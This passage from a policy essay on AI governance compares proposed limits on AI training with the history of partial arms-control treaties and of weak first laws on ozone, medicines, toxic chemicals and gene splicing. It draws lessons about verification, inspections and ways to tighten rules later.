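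The closest evidence about AI itself is the poll described earlier, in which support for banning local data centres fell by 19 points once safety standards were another option. That is about as large as the biggest drop in the carbon tax experiments. It does not show that anyone made a mistake, because some respondents may have wanted safer AI all along and chosen a ban only because they had no other option.

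### How far this carries over to legislators

Expertise does not seem to prevent the effect. More than half of the policy-school graduates had worked in jobs that influenced public policy, and in that group a nudge reduced support for both the carbon tax and an expansion of Social Security. Malhotra and colleagues found a similar response among government officials.

But all these people answered hypothetical questions. A member of Congress also hears from lobbyists, party leaders and donors, and may vote on the same issue several times. A member who wants a strong rule can refuse to support a weak one unless it includes a deadline or a trigger clause, whereas the participants in the experiments couldn't negotiate changes to the policies.

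Congress also has limited time, a problem the experiments could not measure. After passing one AI law, its leaders may move on to other subjects for years, and members can tell voters that they have acted. This could delay a stronger law even if nobody has changed their mind about it. A weak federal law can also do harm more directly if it overrides stronger state laws.

But a weak law can also create an agency, records and officials who know where the gaps are. The history of weak first laws is a better guide than any survey to whether such laws help or hurt overall, because it covers years of lobbying and later votes.

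### When a partial measure does harm

A partial measure is most dangerous when it limits the use of something that keeps accumulating, provides no way to remove the surplus, and is likely to end before anyone has made good use of the delay. Plan A without kill switches could meet all three conditions, while a chip registry meets none. A registry could still weaken support for a limit on training, but mainly if its backers presented it as a complete solution or gave up stronger rules to get it.

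Several studies could provide better evidence on the first danger. AI companies could run similar research projects with different amounts of compute and measure how much faster the projects with more compute progressed. Engineers could build a test cluster, let one team cheat, and time how long another team took to notice and shut the cluster down. If this took more than a few days, kill switches would be little protection against a ten-day explosion. The AI Futures Project also wants a more serious study of how often past agreements decayed and how far Plan A differs from them.

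To test the political danger, researchers could ask legislators whether they support a limit on AI training, after offering a randomly chosen half of them a weaker rule. They would need about 385 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50%. Congress is too small, with 535 members, but American state legislatures have more than 7,000. The researchers should ask the same legislators again several months later, because an effect that fades in a few weeks would matter little to a bill that takes years to pass.

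## What partial arms control agreements led to

The history of arms control shows what happened after rival governments dropped parts of a strict proposal to get a deal, whereas surveys show only what legislators think they would do. Some of the outcomes can be followed over more than sixty years. Because there are only a handful of cases and each outcome had many causes, the cases are better evidence of how a partial agreement can go wrong than of how often it does.

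### The Baruch Plan and the weaker agency that followed

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a report that J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants finished that March. The consultants assumed that inspections alone would never be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread the plants across several countries so that no country would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's backup, in which each superpower builds its data centres within the other's reach, has a similar purpose.

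Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June, made it harsher. In his speech (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded punishments that no great power could veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the Soviet Union would then have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything, so the United States could have abandoned the process halfway without losing much.

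Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite order. Countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would still apply, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

Ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council. A history from OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

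A milder version of the Baruch Plan would probably have failed as well, judging by the Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin did approve a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international inspections under the Security Council, but he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The episode is more useful as evidence about the order of steps. Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk, so a deal on AI probably has a better chance if both sides declare their chips on the same day.

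President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It helped countries use nuclear energy and checked that they did not divert this help to weapons. It had no power to take over uranium plants or ban bombs. India and other developing countries, with Soviet support, opposed even the agency's checks, known as safeguards.

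The IAEA started out weak, but it had inspectors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave them a much larger job. Once the treaty took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons had to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The agency had become important within 13 years of its founding, though by then five countries had the bomb.

### The ban on nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in August 1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists only three tests worldwide in 1959 and 1960, all French. It lists 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962, about 50% more than in 1958, the previous record year. A backlog of untested designs probably explains part of this surge. If so, the surge was an early example of the danger Davidson sees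 in Plan A.

The three governments had meanwhile been negotiating a permanent ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three visits a year would be enough and any more would amount to spying.

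The two sides argued over the number of inspections for years. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union three, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961. Khrushchev renewed it in a letter of 19 December 1962, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. By February 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections and the Soviets would allow two or three.

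Part of the trouble came from two informal conversations without an interpreter. Soviet officials left believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, would accept two to four inspections a year, and Khrushchev agreed to that number. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

The exact number of visits probably mattered less than how inspectors would choose which tremors to visit. If instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test, seven random visits would have a 7% chance of finding it and three visits a 3% chance, so neither would deter much. If better instruments cut the list to ten tremors, the chances would rise to 70% and 30%. Similarly, the 20 surprise inspections a year that the MIRI agreement allows in each country would be far more useful with a good chip registry and good intelligence.

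Western governments had long worried that a treaty without strict checks would set a bad precedent, according to ADST (2016), which collects interviews with former diplomats. They avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The United States and Britain had drafted this narrower treaty in August 1962 as a fallback. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators took up the fallback and initialled a treaty ten days later.

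American officials had to reassure the generals, who wanted to keep testing. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests in August, the same month the three governments signed the treaty. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests after 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
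| All others | 32 | 279 |
| World | 600 | 1,456 |

About 70% of all nuclear tests have taken place since the treaty. The world averaged about 32 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and 44 a year from 1964 to 1996. The treaty may still have slowed testing, since the yearly total never again rose above 79, but it did not stop countries from developing new weapons.

The treaty's three signatories moved their tests underground, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. France and China did not sign and carried out at least 64 atmospheric tests after 1963. *30 years later* (2026), by the doctors' movement against nuclear weapons IPPNW, credits the treaty to protests about the effects of testing on health and the environment. With less fallout, many people probably had less reason to keep protesting. An AI law that ended the most visible harms but left dangerous research alone could similarly weaken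 public support for further limits.

The treaty was also easier to leave than to tighten. Any member could withdraw by giving notice, but an amendment needed a majority that included all three original members. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reports that in 1988 six countries, led by Mexico, proposed extending the ban to underground tests. A conference met in 1991, but the United States and Britain opposed the amendment, and it failed.

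Progress came when the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing in 1990 and the United States did the same in 1992. Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban treaty began in 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996. The treaty has 188 signatures but is still not in force, because all 44 countries that had significant nuclear technology at the time must ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China, which have never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. If the treaty had required only 35 of the 44 to ratify, it would be in force today, though without those three countries.

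Nuclear testing has fallen sharply since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature, even though the treaty has not taken effect. Only ten tests have been recorded since then, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate and work better than the negotiators expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). But short-notice inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

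Governments are still arguing about small underground tests, the problem their predecessors set aside in 1963. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020, but the monitoring data are inconclusive. An inspection of the Chinese site might settle the question. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that China and Russia deny American accusations of testing, and that the United States and Russia have both threatened to resume testing.

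### Limits that moved competition elsewhere

The test ban moved explosions underground. Other partial agreements moved competition from one weapon to another.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They scrapped many ships and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. But they could not agree on a total for cruisers, which were smaller and faster. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but navies could build as many as they liked. They were soon competing to build cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this competition in 1927, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 set totals for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of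 1936.

The treaty had no inspectors, and navies cheated on the ships it did cover. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than to the 33,000 the treaty allowed. They also list the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan only began building it in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it did detect.

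SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a similar gap. It froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles, partly because satellites could count the silos. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see. Both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 missiles. This gave it 1,100 more warheads than single-warhead missiles would have carried, without adding launchers.

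The next agreement, SALT II, would have reduced the number of launchers. But according to Downs and colleagues, it would also have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70% by 1985. Real cuts came with START in 1991, which counted warheads as well as launchers and reduced the warheads it covered by about 40%.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* says that the SALT agreements paved the way for these later cuts. They may have helped, since the two governments learned to discuss their weapons and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. But START came 19 years after SALT I, and by then Mikhail Gorbachev had transformed Soviet foreign policy. People who expect a weak AI deal to grow into a strong one can't count on a similar leader emerging.

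Both the naval treaty and SALT I limited something easy to count and left out a close substitute. Large training runs have many close substitutes, which is one reason the MIRI agreement also restricts algorithm research and further training of finished models. Even then, developers could run a model for longer before it answers. Before dropping one of the agreement's limits, a negotiator should ask how easily companies could use the newly permitted activity to make up for what the remaining limits prevent.

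### Bans with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. Diplomats had first discussed biological and chemical weapons together. They separated the two because biological weapons seemed less useful in war, so governments were willing to ban them without checks. The convention committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

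The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

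Governments then tried to add inspections. They negotiated from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It said the inspections would endanger defence research and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. More than twenty years later, members were still discussing the problem.

Talks on chemical weapons took much longer because the negotiators insisted on checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. In the meantime, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens. But the chemical treaty is much stronger. Members declare their stocks and factories, and a permanent body inspects them. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, roughly 72,000 tonnes.

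The convention also avoids the veto that would weaken the MIRI agreement. A member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. However, no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. International investigators also concluded that Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013, despite the convention's inspections.

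*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology, concludes that verification is essential for judging whether countries comply. The two conventions are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it. A biological arsenal can start from a single vial, whereas a chemical one weighs thousands of tonnes, so inspectors might have missed much of the Soviet biological programme anyway. The Cold War had also ended by 1993, when the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed. There are few other cases to compare, since *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War have required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

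Inspectors can also look in the wrong place, as they did under nuclear safeguards in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers discovered a large secret programme to make material for bombs. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex the IAEA had been visiting. Its inspectors had followed their rules, which in practice confined them to the places and materials Iraq declared.

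The IAEA responded by collecting dust and other samples that can reveal secret work, and by using more intelligence from governments. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare much more and give inspectors access to more places. About 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can refuse. In 1993, when the IAEA demanded access to two suspicious sites in North Korea, the country refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

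The Iraqi case supports Scher and colleagues' view that a registry of declared chips is not enough. Regular visits to well-run declared data centres could create unwarranted confidence in a country's compliance.

### Why good compliance can mislead

Most countries keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without any threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters and that governments should treat violations as problems to solve together. Downs and colleagues object that countries choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require little more than what they would have done anyway.

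They compare this to a school district that cuts its orchestra's rehearsals by 75%. The orchestra switches to easier music, so a sceptical official who counts the wrong notes at its concerts finds no more than in a district with a full budget. She wrongly concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes countries behave very differently than they would without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%, and if one cheats on a deal to cut them, the other punishes it by abandoning the deal for a time. A punishment lasting two rounds is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

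They find the same pattern in real treaties. SALT I and II required little, and by their account so did the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In world trade, rules and enforcement became stricter together. A country that lost a dispute could once block the ruling, but when governments agreed to much freer trade in the 1990s, they also decided that rulings would take effect unless every member objected.

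START and the treaties on medium-range missiles and conventional forces were deep but had little formal enforcement, so they look like exceptions to the theory. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much when it agreed to them that it might have cut its forces anyway. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any deep treaty that works might reflect a change of interests. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement has.

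Their argument is a reason to be wary of high compliance figures for AI agreements. Suppose a country plans to double the size of its largest training run every year. If an agreement set a ceiling at eight times the size of today's largest run, the country could comply fully for three years without changing its plans. That record would be almost no evidence of whether it would obey a ceiling that slowed it down. The agreement could still be worth signing if it brought in inspectors.

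One of their examples shows how to make a demanding rule easier to enforce. From 1954, countries limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Nobody could watch every ship, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Officials could check the tanks in port and detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The inference-only retrofit applies the same idea to data centres, because checking a site's equipment is easier than watching everything the site does.

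### How AI differs from weapons

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between AI and early nuclear technology, most of which make AI harder to control. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI. Atomic energy had little economic value in 1946, but AI already matters to much of the economy, so governments would give up more by limiting it. Countries can observe nuclear tests and missile sites from outside, whereas a data centre looks the same whatever its chips are computing. Hiroshima had already shown people the danger of nuclear weapons, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions.

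The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be the value of being ahead. Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. A few hidden bombs did not threaten to overturn the balance between the superpowers, but a secret AI project might. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the temptation to cheat on an AI deal could keep growing, and so could the punishment needed to deter it.

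*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that arms control is harder when many countries or groups can obtain the technology, and when cheating by one gives others a reason to cheat. The size of frontier data centres makes AI easier to control, but a trained model, unlike a warhead, can be copied onto a hard drive.

AI governance has a few advantages over early nuclear arms control. Advanced chip manufacturing is at least as concentrated as the early nuclear industry was. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946, and that their relations are less zero-sum.

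The lessons about how governments and companies behave carry over best, because they do not depend on the physics of bombs. The lesson about substitutes probably applies even more strongly to AI, because a company can change its training method within weeks, while a navy needed years to design and build a new class of cruiser. The IAEA's slow growth is a less useful model, since following it means assuming that there will be time.

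### Whether governments can add verification later

Several of these agreements began with weak checks or none, and governments later tried to strengthen or add them. The table also includes the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

| Agreement | What was missing | When it came | Wait |
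|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A ban on underground tests, with inspections | In the 1996 treaty, not yet in force | Over 60 years so far |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Wider access beyond declared material | Additional Protocol, 1997 (voluntary) | 29 years |
| SALT I, 1972 | Warhead limits and on-site inspections | START, 1991 | 19 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any inspections | Never | Over 50 years so far |
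| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Measurements at the other side's test site | A new protocol, 1990 | 16 years |

Even the shortest wait is longer than the ten years by which Plan A aims to delay superintelligence. But most of each wait passed before the governments had a strong reason to act, and once they had one, they could move much faster. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and by December 1987 he had signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that let American inspectors into Soviet bases. The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol six years after the discoveries in Iraq. A government that postpones AI inspections would need a similar change of attitude or a similar shock, and then several more years.

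Existing institutions made a difference. When the Iraqi programme came to light, the IAEA had trained inspectors, laboratories and decades of experience, and it could begin using some new methods before the protocol was ready. The Biological Weapons Convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when it got an office of three people, none of whom could have carried out a trial inspection to show doubtful governments how one might work.

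Practical trials helped with the threshold treaty. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Both governments could see what the equipment did and did not reveal. The protocol followed two years later, and the Senate then approved the treaty after a 14-year delay. The test sites and mock agreements that Fist and colleagues propose for AI could serve the same purpose, and they need no treaty.

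Governments found it much easier to add remote monitoring than on-site inspections. Satellites and earthquake sensors improved for decades without anyone's permission, and the test ban's monitoring stations operate even though the treaty is not in force. Inspectors need the host country's consent, and a country has little reason to give it once it has what it wanted from the deal. A reduced AI agreement could therefore leave improvements in satellite and intelligence work for later, but it should settle at the start who the inspectors are, let them visit at least a few data centres, and set dates when their access will widen unless both governments vote to stop it.

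## What became of weak first laws on ozone, medicines, chemicals and gene splicing

Of the four sets of rules, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer improved fastest. American medicines law grew much stricter in two steps, though the first took 32 years. The main American law on toxic chemicals hardly changed for forty years, and the rules on gene splicing became looser. This is a mixed record for ordinary regulation, which ought to tighten more easily than arms control treaties because a legislature can strengthen its own laws without a rival's consent.

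### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its text, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each country's CFC use at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then required cuts of 20% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Use of halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, was only frozen. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer, and the members left decisions about how to deal with violations until their first meeting.

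They soon went much further. The Marine Mammal Commission reprints the text that replaced both of the 1987 cuts.

| Version | CFC use at least halved | CFC use ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 treaty | July 1998 | No date |
| 1990 changes | 1995 | 2000 |
| 1992 changes | 1994 (a cut of 75%) | 1996 |

The dates are for richer countries. Between mid-1989 and the end of 2010, the 1987 schedule would have let such a country use about 14 times what it used in 1986. The 1992 schedule cut that total to about five times its 1986 use.

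Several provisions made the treaty easy to tighten, a feature known as a ratchet. Expert panels had to report before a review in 1990, and again at least every four years. After a review, members could deepen the cuts by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The decision bound all members six months later, including those that had voted against it, and no parliament had to ratify it. Cancelling the 50% cut was harder, because the two-thirds majority also had to account for two thirds of consumption. A small group of countries with 40% of consumption could therefore have blocked a cancellation but not a deeper cut. Adding new gases took longer, since countries had to ratify the change.

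The treaty also made staying out costly by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later had to stop importing products that contained them. From 1993, CFCs that a member exported to a non-member counted against the exporter's own limit. The treaty needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided those countries accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so no small country could hold it up alone, as one could with the comprehensive nuclear test ban.

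The phase-out depended on scientific evidence and industry interests as well as procedure. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but they did not establish that CFCs were the cause until around the time governments signed the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It was developing substitutes, and stricter limits would create a market for them. The treaty had helped make substitutes cheap by giving companies a reason to develop them, so Downs and colleagues would be only partly right to say that a treaty is easy to strengthen when compliance is this cheap.

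An AI agreement could copy the voting rules and the trade limits, but the review schedule would be far too slow. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a FLOP threshold would be 81 times too loose after four years. With a review every three months, it would become about 30% too loose between reviews. AI companies also lack an obvious substitute. A refrigerator works about as well with another gas, but a company that wants superintelligence would not be satisfied with a safer but less capable product.

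### Medicines

The first American medicines law, passed in 1906, mainly required honest labels. A company could sell a new drug without testing it. In 1933 Walter Campbell, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), briefed Rexford Tugwell, a senior official in the Agriculture Department, on the law's faults. According to the FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018), Campbell left with permission to draft a new law instead of amending the old one.

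The bill then spent five years in Congress. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but still had not acted. That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made, but it would have had no case if the label had said "solution". Its legal grounds were that the company had called the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not.

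President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. It required companies to provide scientific proof that a new drug was safe before they sold it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. The disaster sped up an existing bill. The public outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. Because the bill had long been in preparation, Congress could strengthen it quickly once the deaths gave it a reason to.

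The next drug law followed a similar course. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mostly because he thought prices were too high. His bill also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The bill was much weaker by July 1962, when newspapers reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Congress then passed a stronger version, which became law that October.

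The thalidomide disaster was a failure of safety, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have prevented it. Kelsey had held the drug back under the 1938 law. Congress added the requirement because it was already in Kefauver's draft, though his proposals on prices were dropped. A disaster can therefore determine when a law passes without shaping what it requires. People who want a particular AI rule have good reason to draft it before an incident, even if the incident that happens is not the one they expect.

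The 1962 law also applied to products already on sale. The FDA had received more than 13,000 drug applications since 1938, according to OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*. The agency reviewed some 3,400 products it had approved in those years and found roughly 30% of them ineffective. A similar provision in an AI law would let regulators re-examine models released under weaker rules.

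The long gaps between these laws are discouraging. The weak 1906 law lasted 32 years, and Congress took another 24 years to require proof that drugs worked. If Kokotajlo's forecast for automated AI research is roughly right, there is little time to wait for a disaster. The pattern also depends on a disaster that people can see, trace to its cause and survive, and an AI takeover might leave nobody able to amend the law.

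### Toxic chemicals

Asbestos killed at least 300,000 Americans in the twentieth century, by a low estimate that Rothschild (2023) cites in *Unreasonable Risk*. But the diseases it causes can take decades to appear, so no single event forced Congress to act the way the 105 deaths of 1937 had.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed new chemicals, but tens of thousands already in use could stay on the market without safety tests. To restrict one of these, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome rule that would reduce the risk enough.

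The EPA chose asbestos as its test case. It announced its plans in 1979 and banned most uses ten years later. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban only with no further action. They said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, worked out the costs and benefits, and moved up one step at a time. It could impose a ban only if every milder measure would leave too much risk.

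The court also criticized how the EPA weighed costs and benefits. The agency estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. For asbestos pipe alone, it expected to save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. But it had counted only the lives saved in the first 13 years and treated later ones as an extra benefit of unknown size. The judges did not accept that this unknown benefit could justify the ban however much it cost. They also objected that the EPA had not assessed the dangers of substitute materials, some of which also cause cancer.

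Rothschild, drawing on internal EPA documents, disputes the usual view that the law made an asbestos ban impossible. She found that the White House budget office, lobbied by the asbestos industry, had caused most of the delay. EPA officials had also left known illnesses and risks to the general public out of their analysis, assumed that protective equipment would keep workers safe, and refused to put a monetary value on lives. She argues that with a fuller count, the EPA could have shown that the benefits of a ban exceeded the costs. If she is right, the burden of proof was heavy but could have been met. The EPA nevertheless did not reissue the ban, and it did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section until Congress changed the law.

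Pressure for change came from the states, which by the 2010s had passed more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals. Manufacturers could not easily make a different product for each state, so they began to ask for a single federal standard. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to ignore costs when judging whether a risk was unreasonable, though not when choosing what to do about it. It also set deadlines for reviewing chemicals already in use. In exchange, once the EPA had found a chemical safe enough, the states could generally no longer restrict it.

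Rothschild thinks Democrats made a bad deal, because the EPA could still reach the wrong conclusion about a chemical by ignoring some of the ways people are exposed to it. She says it did so under the first Trump administration. The reform also took away some of the states' freedom to adopt stricter rules, though that freedom had driven the reform. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, lets any member adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires.

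The results so far are mixed. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American industry still used. Industry groups said the ban was too strict, while a union and health groups wanted it to go further. In November 2026 the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them. Gelman notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026) that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. The ban came 45 years after the EPA first announced its plans.

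The judges did not say whether the ban was justified. Two months earlier, another panel of the court had overturned the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the panel found the agency's risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence. In 2026 the EPA was also working on a rule that would let it leave some uses and exposures out of its reviews, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists and health advocates were urging the Senate not to weaken the Act. The Act, which took forty years to strengthen, may soon be weakened.

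An AI law could easily repeat the mistake of the 1976 chemicals law. If regulators could stop a training run only after showing that the model was dangerous and that no milder measure would be enough, they would need evidence about a model that did not exist yet, and the company would hold most of that evidence. The 1938 medicines law put the burden of proof on the company instead. That rule would be much stricter for AI than it was for drugs, because a few days of animal tests would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, but nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. A legislature that lacks the votes for such a rule could limit it to models above a high level of capability.

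### Gene splicing

In 1974, soon after biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments. The group feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

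The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the idea into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding, but a company that used its own money could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced bills to cover every laboratory, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on all laboratories there.

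The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed little or no special approval. This was probably right. Specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and experiments on mice suggested that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria made it less infectious. No known outbreak came from the research. Because the precautions were guidelines, the NIH could loosen them as evidence came in, without waiting for Congress.

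But the rules still did not cover privately funded work. When the government grew worried in 2014 about experiments that could make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous, its main response was again to pause its own funding. This gap would be much larger for AI. The NIH paid for much of the early work on gene splicing, but private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI training, so conditions on federal research grants would miss almost all of it.

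The gene-splicing case also shows why a first law should not be judged only by whether it became stricter. If AI turned out to be easier to control than Kokotajlo fears, a good law would become less strict. The biologists could learn from small experiments in sealed rooms before anyone tried anything riskier. AI developers can similarly learn from weaker models, though the worst failures may not show up in them.

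### Why some of these laws tightened

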